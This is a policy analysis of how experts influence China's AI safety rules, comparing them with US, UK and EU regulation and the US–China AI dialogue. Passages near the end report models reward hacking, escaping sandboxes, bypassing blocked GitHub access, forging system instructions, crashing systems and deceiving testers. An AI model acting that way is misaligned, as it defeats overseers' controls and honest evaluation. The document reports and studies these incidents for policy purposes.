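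Some of this advice also came from outside the CPPCC. Zong Qiang of China Telecom, an NPC deputy, warned at the Two Sessions that AI-written malicious code and live voice deepfakes were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 per cent, which can hardly be true of fraud in general. Like Qi and Zhou Hongyi, he proposed using AI for defence, and he also proposed a dedicated law. If officials adopted the advice they shared, nobody could tell from the resulting text which of the three had persuaded them.

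Events over the summer explain the most striking parts of Framework 3.0 better than anything members said in March. TC260 drew on industry reports for its boxed cases of models that escaped from tests, and the attack on Hugging Face took place in July.

Advice that follows a policy is also easily mistaken for advice that led to it. On 15 May a Shaanxi newspaper printed a written speech on the risks of agents by the Shaanxi branch of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the eight small parties, for a consultation held by the provincial CPPCC. The party asked for liability to be divided into layers, so that victims of an accident would have someone to blame and somewhere to claim compensation. The CAC's opinions had come out on 8 May, a week before the speech was printed, so the party was not clearly ahead of the regulators, as a comparison with the September framework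 alone might suggest. The party may have written the speech earlier, and liability was already a familiar worry, which Xue Hui had raised in Hangzhou in January.

Qi may also have had a more direct route than his CPPCC seat. Version 3.0 had 26 institutes, universities and companies among its drafters. If Qi-Anxin was one of them, its engineers could have suggested wording for the text. The company would have had that influence whether or not its chairman was a political adviser.

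### Three years of asking for an AI law

Chinese scholars were drafting an AI law well before CPPCC members called for one in March 2025. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a text that a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in August 2023. Li Jinghong and Zhang Yi may therefore have been passing on an idea that academics had already worked out in detail. China Daily reported that NPC deputies were also asking for stronger legal protections that week, shortly after DeepSeek's January release had made AI a leading topic of the session.

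The government had also considered a comprehensive, standalone AI law in earlier legislative plans, but recent work has moved away from it, according to Chambers, which publishes guides for lawyers. The members were therefore asking for something the state had already put on its agenda and then decided not to hurry.

In October 2025 legislators took a smaller step by adding AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the amendment was meant to address new developments and challenges, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025). The bill also revised legal liability and brought the law into line with the Civil Code and the rules on personal information. Zhang Yi had wanted legislation that balanced security with development, and the amendment's article promoting AI's "safe and sound development"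 does so in a sense. But that phrase is so common in Chinese policy that we can't tell from it where the idea came from, and the article gave developers no new duties.

Officials have since given somewhat different signals about a broader law. In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. AI Safety in China found the wording essentially identical to the previous year's, except that AI now had its own sentence. The justice minister, He Rong, sounded keener and pledged to speed up both research and legislation.

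In April Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, set out his thinking in an academic journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy in the article. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in May Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, listed "comprehensive legislation" for AI among the year's priorities. This could mean one large law or a coordinated set of smaller changes, and she did not specify which in her remarks.

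The fullest statement came from the NDRC. On 3 November one of its senior officials, Wang Ruomeng, said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI models through their whole life cycle. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, presents the planned safety standards as among China's most complete guidance so far on preventing loss of control. According to Wang, the new rules would:

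- support the supply of data, computing power and algorithms;
- regulate the most important uses of AI;
- set safety standards and ethical guidelines from development to operation;
- give companies a transition period and allow trials in sandboxes for each industry;
- require developers and operators to manage risks and to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Officials would also review the rules regularly and change those that no longer worked. Wang promised close monitoring of job losses and a wide safety net for workers.

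Several of these points resemble what members had asked for. Li Jinghong wanted a law that covered employment and data supply. Miao supported sandboxes, and Wang Jing of Newland wanted some tolerance of mistakes. This is also the only case in which the advisers are known to have met the agency concerned. NDRC officials attended the CPPCC's "AI Plus" consultation on 31 July.

The NDRC had already promised AI legislation and a risk control framework in March, four months before the July meeting. TC260's framework also included sandboxes, and the Five-Year Plan covered jobs. The meeting could still have affected details, such as the transition period. An account of who made each suggestion would help show whether it did.

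Disclosure of incidents may be the most demanding item on Wang's list, since existing rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. No CPPCC member asked for disclosure in published accounts of their proposals, so if the NDRC makes it a legal duty, the members' public advice will not be the reason.

No comprehensive AI law was in force by early December 2026, so the members had not got the law they asked for. Parts of what they proposed have been adopted, but those could plausibly have come from several other sources.

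### Two answers from Shanghai

A ministry's written reply should be the best evidence, because the official who writes it has to address the member's suggestions. No reply by the CAC or the industry ministry to the 2026 proposals on AI security is known. On 30 November, CPPCC leaders heard a report on the year's key proposals, but Xinhua didn't name any of them.

Local governments publish more. 上海市浦东新区科技和经济委员会's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025) replies to a CPPCC proposal from the federation of industry and commerce in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The federation wanted the district to speed up the development of large AI models. The district's science and economy commission prepared the reply with several other offices, including the local cyberspace office, and marked the proposal "resolved or adopted".

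The commission begins by praising the proposal's broad vision and its "very important" value as a reference. It then says that the district is speeding up work on a computing centre, that in 2024 the National Data Administration approved a project to coordinate computing with electricity supply, and that Pudong is installing computing capacity for government use ahead of demand.

These are real measures, and a department that can cite them would do well on Felix Wiebrecht's five-grade scale for replies. But the approval came the year before the reply, and work on the computing centre was already under way. The federation may have encouraged the district to go faster, or it may have asked for something it knew the district was already doing, which is a safe way to have a proposal adopted. The proposal would count as "resolved or adopted" in either case.

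A more relevant example comes from Putuo, another Shanghai district, although it involves a deputy to the local people's congress rather than a CPPCC member. The deputy, Hu Zhenquan, wanted Putuo to become a regional model for AI and security. The district's science commission (上海市普陀区科学技术委员会) replied in *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的答复* (2026) that it had included his proposed open public platform for agents in the year's priorities for the cybersecurity industry. It promised ready-made security tools for agents and support for start-up projects in agent security, and said it would encourage companies to set up joint laboratories with universities.

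The district's data bureau contributed to the commission's answer. 上海市普陀区数据局's *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的会办意见* (2026) is the bureau's separate note for the commission to use in a single reply. In it, the bureau offered to work with AI security companies and universities on seven subjects, including agents, models and illegal content. Readers may therefore need these supporting notes as well as the final letter to learn which official accepted an idea.

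The evidence of influence is stronger for Hu than for any of the national advisers, because an official document credits his idea and describes what the district did with it. The subject also suited Putuo, which already had a cybersecurity industry park to promote. An idea that brings business to a local park faces much less resistance than one that would restrict companies.

The data bureau's note also contains the phrase 以模制模, "using models to control models". It differs from the slogan Zhou Hongyi used in April by one character, which is pronounced the same way. Hu's platform closely resembles one that Zhou asked for in March. Neither official document mentions Zhou, and the most likely explanation is that such ideas circulate widely in the security industry. A matching phrase is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it seems, unless only the person who supposedly supplied it was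 using it.

### Joining the people who write the standards

Many experts can take part in AI policy without a seat in the CPPCC, most directly through TC260, where they have access to the text of proposed standards. Its working group on AI safety standards met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

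An engineer at such a meeting can object to a definition or suggest a different number, while a CPPCC member sends a request and waits for the answer. The standards work also moves quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 asked for organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks. Standards on labelling AI content had gone from an item in a draft plan to being in force within about nine months.

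The industry ministry has planned its own committee to cover subjects including AI safety, ethics and data security. An "authoritative expert" would chair it, with specialists from research institutes as vice-chairs. Companies, universities, industry associations and outside testing bodies would fill the other seats, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) would serve as the secretariat.

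Access to these groups is wide but unequal. Alibaba can send specialists to every meeting, while a professor with no assistants might manage one or two. Companies also have to meet the standards they help write, so a developer has a reason to prefer safety tests its models can already pass. CPPCC members have commercial interests too, but they can't vote on the wording of a test.

### Lectures and advisory posts

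Politburo study sessions offer the highest access, but to very few people. The leaders usually hear a lecture by an invited specialist, who in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The public normally learns what Xi said but not what the lecturer said, so outsiders can't tell whether the call for AI emergency response came from Zheng, Party staff or Xi. Scholars can't apply to speak, and the leaders choose the subject.

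Some academics have a more lasting role. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council and has chaired an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up. The committee published principles in 2019. A post like this lets a scholar comment while officials are still deciding whether to have a policy. A CPPCC member can do so only by guessing what officials are working on or by being invited to the relevant meeting.

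Experts can also write for Party officials. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government, published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Zeng compared a possible AI catastrophe to the Chernobyl disaster. Zeng argued that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans) until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. He also wanted humans to stay involved whenever AI improves itself, and he wanted countries to agree on safety "red lines".

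Colville thinks many of these ideas will be new to the paper's readers, but the cybersecurity bodies were already familiar with them, since TC260 had raised self-improving AI in its preface two weeks earlier. Zeng's article is more likely to matter by making county and provincial officials receptive to rules that others write.

Almost anyone can submit a public comment. The Chinese intellectual property firm Kangxin (2026) describes a recent example. The National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI on 26 November and accepted comments by email until 6 December. Commenters had to give their name, organisation and contact details. Ten days is enough for a company with a legal department, but very little for a small charity that first has to find out the draft exists.

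### A safety institute without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself.

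CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Some members independently evaluate models for risks ranging from damage to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, although the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. One surprising member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to balance the members who care most about safety. A coalition also means the government doesn't have to choose one institution as the national leader.

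Its people are well connected. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

Singer and colleagues also see signs that the group "may be" influencing the leadership, and cite a speech by Xi. The timing fits, because scientists in these circles had been warning about extreme risks since the late 2010s. But DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had already made AI an urgent subject for Xi, and Chinese leaders could also read about the risks in reports by foreign laboratories. The researchers think the state backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants a place in international discussions.

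Geopolitechs expected in September 2025 that a new world AI organisation promoted by China would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. Even if that happened, Xue and Yao would keep the standing with officials that they had before CnAISDA existed.

| Route | Who can use it | Who receives the advice | What the adviser gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPCC proposal | Members | The responsible ministry | A written reply |
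| TC260 working group | Organisations that take part | The drafters and, through them, the CAC | A hand in the text |
| Politburo study session | A scholar invited to lecture | The top leadership | Usually nothing public |
| Government advisory post | Appointed experts | Ministers and their staff | Usually nothing public |
| CnAISDA | Its member institutions and experts | The government and foreign counterparts | Standing at home and abroad |
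| Public comment | Anyone who gives a name and contact details | The agency that wrote the draft | Often nothing |

A ministry must answer a CPPCC proposal in writing to the member who submitted it, which a professor who lectures to the Politburo can't demand. The CPPCC also admits people whose fields have no place in a standards committee, such as the president of an opera academy. But a proposal usually reaches the ministry as a finished request, and the member may never see the draft it was meant to change.

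### Have academics changed the rules?

Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but that many of their discussions seemed to have limited influence on policy. The model law supports this. China still has no law of that kind more than three years after scholars drafted it, though ministers are now talking about legislation again.

Standards are different, because many leading experts appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the framework, and documents of that kind feed into standards. This is compatible with Geopolitechs' complaint, since a scholar who argues in public for a new law is asking the leadership to make a political decision, while one who joins a drafting group is helping to carry out a decision the CAC has already made. For example, the CAC decided that AI-generated images must carry a visible label, and specialists could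 then help settle how large the lettering should be.

Being named in the acknowledgements is weak evidence of influence, because TC260 could have thanked a university for a memorandum it ignored. Measuring an expert's contribution would require comparing successive drafts with the comments each organisation sent in.

The 2023 rules on generative AI show how hard this question can be to answer, even when the draft and final texts are both public. Fujio Kawashima (2025) of Kobe University, in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes an abrupt turn between the two. The CAC's draft of April 2023 imposed strong controls on AI from development to public service. The final version, issued three months later, gives innovation more room and exempts models that companies develop without offering them to the public.

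The final rules were milder than the draft the CAC published for comment in April, so academics could reasonably see this as a success. But the CAC issued the draft alone and the final rules with six other bodies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries. All three have reasons to protect Chinese developers and far more influence with the CAC than a law professor does. The scholars may have supplied the arguments that the three bodies used, in which case both groups would deserve some credit.

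Catastrophic risk is probably the best example of academics changing what officials discuss. Scientists raised it when few people in government did, and TC260 now lists deceiving testers as a fault that models already have. The incidents of 2026 made that change easier, but officials needed someone to explain what the incidents meant, and Chinese researchers had been studying the problem for years. So far the researchers have had more success getting these risks into speeches and voluntary frameworks than into binding rules.

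## How does China's approach differ from those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union?

In China, a company must pass a government test before it offers a chatbot to the public. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no such rule. The Chinese test mostly measures what a chatbot will say, whereas British and American government scientists test whether a new model can break into networks or help make weapons. They need the developer's consent to test a model before its release. The EU can impose very large fines on developers of dangerous models but leaves most of the testing to the developers.

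| Early December 2026 | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The CAC, alongside several ministries | No single body; the White House, federal departments and the states share the work | The science and technology department, with existing regulators | The AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other AI |
| What counts as a security risk | Illegal content, data leaks, attacks, loss of control, foreign supply cut-offs | Mainly hacking, weapons and foreign models; also loss of control in state laws | Hacking, weapons, crime and loss of control | "Systemic risk" from powerful models; harm to health, safety and rights from particular uses |
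| What is binding | CAC rules and the laws behind them | State laws and general federal law | General law only | The AI Act |
| Who tests before release | Provincial cyberspace offices, mainly for content | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The developer |
| How outsiders advise | CPPCC proposals, standards groups | Congressional hearings | Evidence to parliamentary committees | A scientific panel |

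### Who leads, and what they can enforce

The CAC's closest foreign equivalent is probably the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The top fine for prohibited content under China's Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, a little over €1 million. Chinese companies may worry more about suspension than fines, because the CAC can order it without first winning a long legal dispute.

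The Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The largest Chinese training runs exceed 10^25 operations, so a Chinese model sold in Europe could face these duties and still be far below the compute threshold in Beijing's draft export list. The EU has postponed most duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

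No one in the United States has comparable authority. OhmyNews describes security policy as scattered among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Defense Department, with states such as California and companies' own policies filling the gap. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", which may eventually bring some of this work together. The federal testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot fine developers or block releases. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

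On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. TC260's framework is also voluntary, but it feeds into standards that the CAC can apply when a company files a chatbot. The American government has no similar filing system through which to apply the accord.

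California goes further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's 2023 measures exempt internal models from filing, so California's law is stricter on this point. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. The Trump administration opposes separate state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

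Britain still has no general AI law. Its regulators for privacy, finance, medicine and online content apply their existing powers when a company uses AI in their field. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, researches and tests powerful models but cannot regulate them.

### Testing without power, and power without the tests

Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that the British and American institutes, unlike CnAISDA, tested models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two institutes also explored "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

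Kimi K3 escaped from the British institute's test environment, which researchers said showed that the model lacked cybersecurity controls, according to Ding and Anderson. This is more worrying than an offensive answer to a political question. Voluntary testing can reveal such problems, but the institute had no power to make the developer, Moonshot, fix anything.

The CAC can keep a public chatbot off the market, but the test it relies on doesn't measure a chatbot's hacking skills. The CAC could change that fairly easily by having TC260 add capability tests to the standard and then expecting companies to pass them. It would need people who could run the tests, though, and the provincial cyberspace offices now mainly check content. Britain already has the testers, but making tests compulsory would probably require an Act of Parliament.

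The European system depends on companies testing their own models honestly. The AI Office can check by running its own evaluation, with help from outside experts, but companies don't need its approval before releasing a model. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them.

### Taking one proposal to four governments

The computer scientist on the CPPCC wants companies to report every escaped AI agent. She could have suggested this in Washington, London or Brussels too, but in Beijing she would receive at least a written reply if her proposal were accepted.

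In Washington, she would need an invitation from a congressional committee to testify. She could then tell legislators on camera that the government had failed, and a senator could put her question to an official or a company executive at the same hearing. Committees can compel witnesses to attend, but nobody has to respond to a witness's proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. His proposal was widely reported, but more than three years later no such agency exists.

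In London, she could send written evidence to a parliamentary committee without an invitation. If the committee adopted her idea in its report, the government would be expected to respond, normally within two months. For example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers can reject such recommendations, but they have to give their reasons publicly.

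In Brussels, the most direct route would be a place on the AI Act's scientific panel, which has up to 60 members. The Commission selects them for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office may then use its powers to investigate, but it is not obliged to.

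| | CPPCC proposal | Congressional hearing | UK committee report | EU panel alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the advisers | The Communist Party | The congressional committee | The committee invites witnesses; anyone may write in | The European Commission |
| Typical subject | Any policy | Any policy, or one company's conduct | Any policy | One suspected dangerous model |
| Who must answer | The responsible ministry | Nobody | The government | Nobody, though the AI Office may investigate |
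| Where the answer appears | In a letter to the member, sometimes published | In testimony, if anyone gives one | In a published response | In the Office's action, if it takes any |

An official at the CAC has to read a CPPCC member's proposal and write back, even if the member is unknown and the idea is inconvenient, whereas an American witness is not owed a reply. British ministries are under a similar expectation but respond in public, which makes it harder for them to promise a committee one thing and do another. The EU's panel has the narrowest job, but its advice can start an investigation of a named company more directly than advice in the other three systems can.

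The rules on conflicts of interest differ too. Qi Xiangdong and Zhou Hongyi advise the Chinese government on AI security, which their companies sell. American committees often invite executives with similar interests, such as Altman. The European panel excluded anyone who depended on an AI developer, so it lost some of the people who know most about how the newest models behave.

### Who may criticise the government in public?

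American legislators, researchers and company executives openly criticise AI policy. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and demanded that Congress "rein in frontier AI labs", pause advanced development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was criticising Congress as well as the industry. She could not make the administration respond, but only voters or Congress itself could remove her from office for saying it.

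Chinese experts can publicly warn of serious AI dangers, within limits. In his *Study Times* article on the danger of an AI Chernobyl, translated by Colville, Zeng Yi blamed "the world" for putting competition before governance and letting "information silos" hide problems. Writing as bluntly about the CAC's exam, or about the leadership's drive to spread AI through the economy, would be much riskier for the writer. CPPCC members may criticise how officials carry out a policy, but the Party decides who becomes a member.

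Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that he saw more similarities than differences between the safety problems in China and the United States. He said the difference was that these problems "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". This makes it hard to compare how worried the two governments are. Outsiders can watch American officials disagree, but a similar dispute between the CAC and the industry ministry might be visible only as an unexplained change between two drafts.

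After three years of hearings, open letters and resignations, the United States still has no federal law on frontier models, while China has issued rules on several kinds of AI service. Public argument doesn't necessarily lead to better rules, but it is a way to find out about failures that a ministry and a company would both prefer to keep quiet.

### What developers disclose about their own models

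OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about serious incidents than any Chinese developer. Over the summer, both reported that their models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Colville points out that they reported this even though no comprehensive federal rule guaranteed public disclosure. But the public first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI, whose agents had reached the internet through an internal tool for downloading software, published its own account later, presumably in part because of public pressure.

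Chinese developers disclose problems with their models mostly in technical papers. Colville went through those published in 2026 and found that the models share the basic fault behind the Hugging Face attack, "reward hacking". This is when a model finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task. Alibaba's Qwen team called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

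In the papers, some developers admit problems with their own models. DeepSeek reported that its model was denied access to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and reached it by another route. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Xiaomi and Z.ai described agents that looked for answers outside the test, using whatever network access their sandboxes allowed.

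Other papers disclose less. MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but did not mention sandbox escapes. Moonshot did not mention that its model tends to look for answers online. Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Kimi K3 in a badly configured sandbox in August, and the model went straight to GitHub. In September Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with several other models and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, though Qwen3.8 also tried. The paper did not measure how often any of the models succeeded, and a company's ranking of its rival needs independent checking.

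None of the papers reports a model that broke through a properly configured sandbox or caused an incident in another organisation's systems. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. That seems to conflict with Kimi K3's escape in Britain, unless the British sandbox had a flaw and so was not properly configured. The reported escape on Tencent's cloud is another possible exception, though a weak one. Chinese models may have caused fewer serious incidents, or they may have caused some that nobody published.

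The legal duties don't settle the question, because none of the four systems generally obliges a developer to tell the public about an incident with its model:

| | Report to the authorities | Compulsory publication |
|---|---|---|
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within hours | None on incidents |
| United States | No general federal duty; in California, critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In California, a risk plan and a report with each new frontier model |
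| United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI models | None specific to AI models |
| European Union | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models, without undue delay | A summary of the training data |

California comes closest to what the computer scientist wants. The incidents that developers must report there include a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception need not have caused any damage. The duty is still narrower than the one she wants, because an agent that escaped a sandbox only to check a park's opening hours probably wouldn't qualify. The reports are confidential and go to the state's emergency services office.

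China also controls what companies can publish about other people's systems. Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 and claimed that all of them were already public. It later took the ledger down and said future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. This is defensible, because a list of unrepaired flaws helps attackers. But it also means that a developer willing to disclose a problem may need the government's cooperation. Colville also notes that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy for employees who disagree with their managers.

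### Does China regulate content and the West capability?

Much of the evidence fits this common contrast. Nearly all of the 31 risks in the CAC's exam concern a chatbot's answers. California and the EU identify the models that need the most attention by the computing power used to train them, a rough measure of capability. OhmyNews reports that the US Congress has been discussing audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, all of which are responses to how powerful a model is.

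China's draft export list is the clearest counterexample. It covers hacking tools, and its compute threshold for large models is the same as California's. The drafters may have borrowed the figure from American policy, where it first appeared in a 2023 executive order. Chinese developers have also cut their models' offensive cyber skills, whatever their reasons. But the list covers only exports, so a Chinese company could still use an equally capable hacking model at home without passing a capability test.

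Western governments regulate content too. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal material whether a person or a machine produced it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Few people would call it censorship if a Western legislature passed a rule like China's against making an AI avatar of someone without their consent, which AFP cites as an example of how China already regulates AI.

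The American government has also tested AI models for political content. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered performance and security, and also counted how often they repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It found four times as many in DeepSeek's models as in the American models it used for comparison. The evaluation shows that the American government treats some political answers as a security problem when the model is Chinese. Wang Lihong's complaint about misleading foreign test reports may have been about evaluations of this kind, though the press accounts of her talk don't name any. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This is much weaker than the CAC's control, because an American company can ignore the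 standard if it doesn't want federal contracts.

OhmyNews argues instead that the United States regulates how powerful AI is, China regulates what AI does, and South Korea regulates where people use it. This description of China fits its recent work on agents better than "content" does, since a rule about an agent's permissions has nothing to do with speech. The EU fits more than one category, because it has one set of rules for powerful models and another for uses such as recruitment. The description of the United States is true mainly of its debates and state laws, since no federal law yet regulates models based on how powerful they are.

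The contrast therefore accurately describes the tests that China makes compulsory, but it is misleading about most other things. It will probably become less accurate if China adopts the export list and the mandatory standard on agent safety.

### How the US–China dialogue began

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

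Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not up for discussion. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except for the name of the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls the "AI Dialogue". Trump claimed that Xi liked his term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not commit to using it (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

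China's commerce ministry says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first session of the AI dialogue during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*), although some reports described the meeting planned for November as the first. Both governments' announcements refer to the "next" exchange, which supports the ministry's account.

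Bessent said the United States and China could discuss how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

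### What has followed

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without a human involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The public Chinese account, from Xinhua, is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in this account, Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That could include weapons, but it doesn't commit China's armed forces to anything specific.

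In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Days later, on 20 November, he announced in Washington that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The statements are compatible if Trump wants a deal between the two governments and no international body. By contrast, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)), and the foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre.

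Officials scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Whether the session took place that day is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why the two systems are hard to connect

The first difficulty is that the negotiators don't run AI safety in either country. Bessent and He lead the trade talks, which include the AI dialogue. Their access to Xi and Trump means they can get quick decisions, but a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too, and the trade truce has been extended only two months beyond 10 November. In the earlier dialogue, the CAC was one of several supporting agencies, while the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue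 After Trump Visit*). In Geopolitechs' view, China saw those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like the earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Placing the new dialogue under trade seems closer to China's approach.

Bessent's Treasury is in charge of building trust on AI safety, but it also works on the chip restrictions that TC260 lists as an AI security risk. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Even if Washington keeps chips off the agenda, Chinese officials will still have the restrictions in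 mind. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The United States and China would have trouble discussing AI testing because their institutions have different roles. CAISI evaluates hacking skills and could explain its methods, but it's not obvious which Chinese body should meet with it. The CAC has legal authority over testing but mostly examines content. Some of CnAISDA's members test for catastrophic risks, but they don't speak for the regulator. A Chinese delegation should probably include both, because otherwise the Americans would be talking either to people who can't change the rules or to people who don't run the relevant tests.

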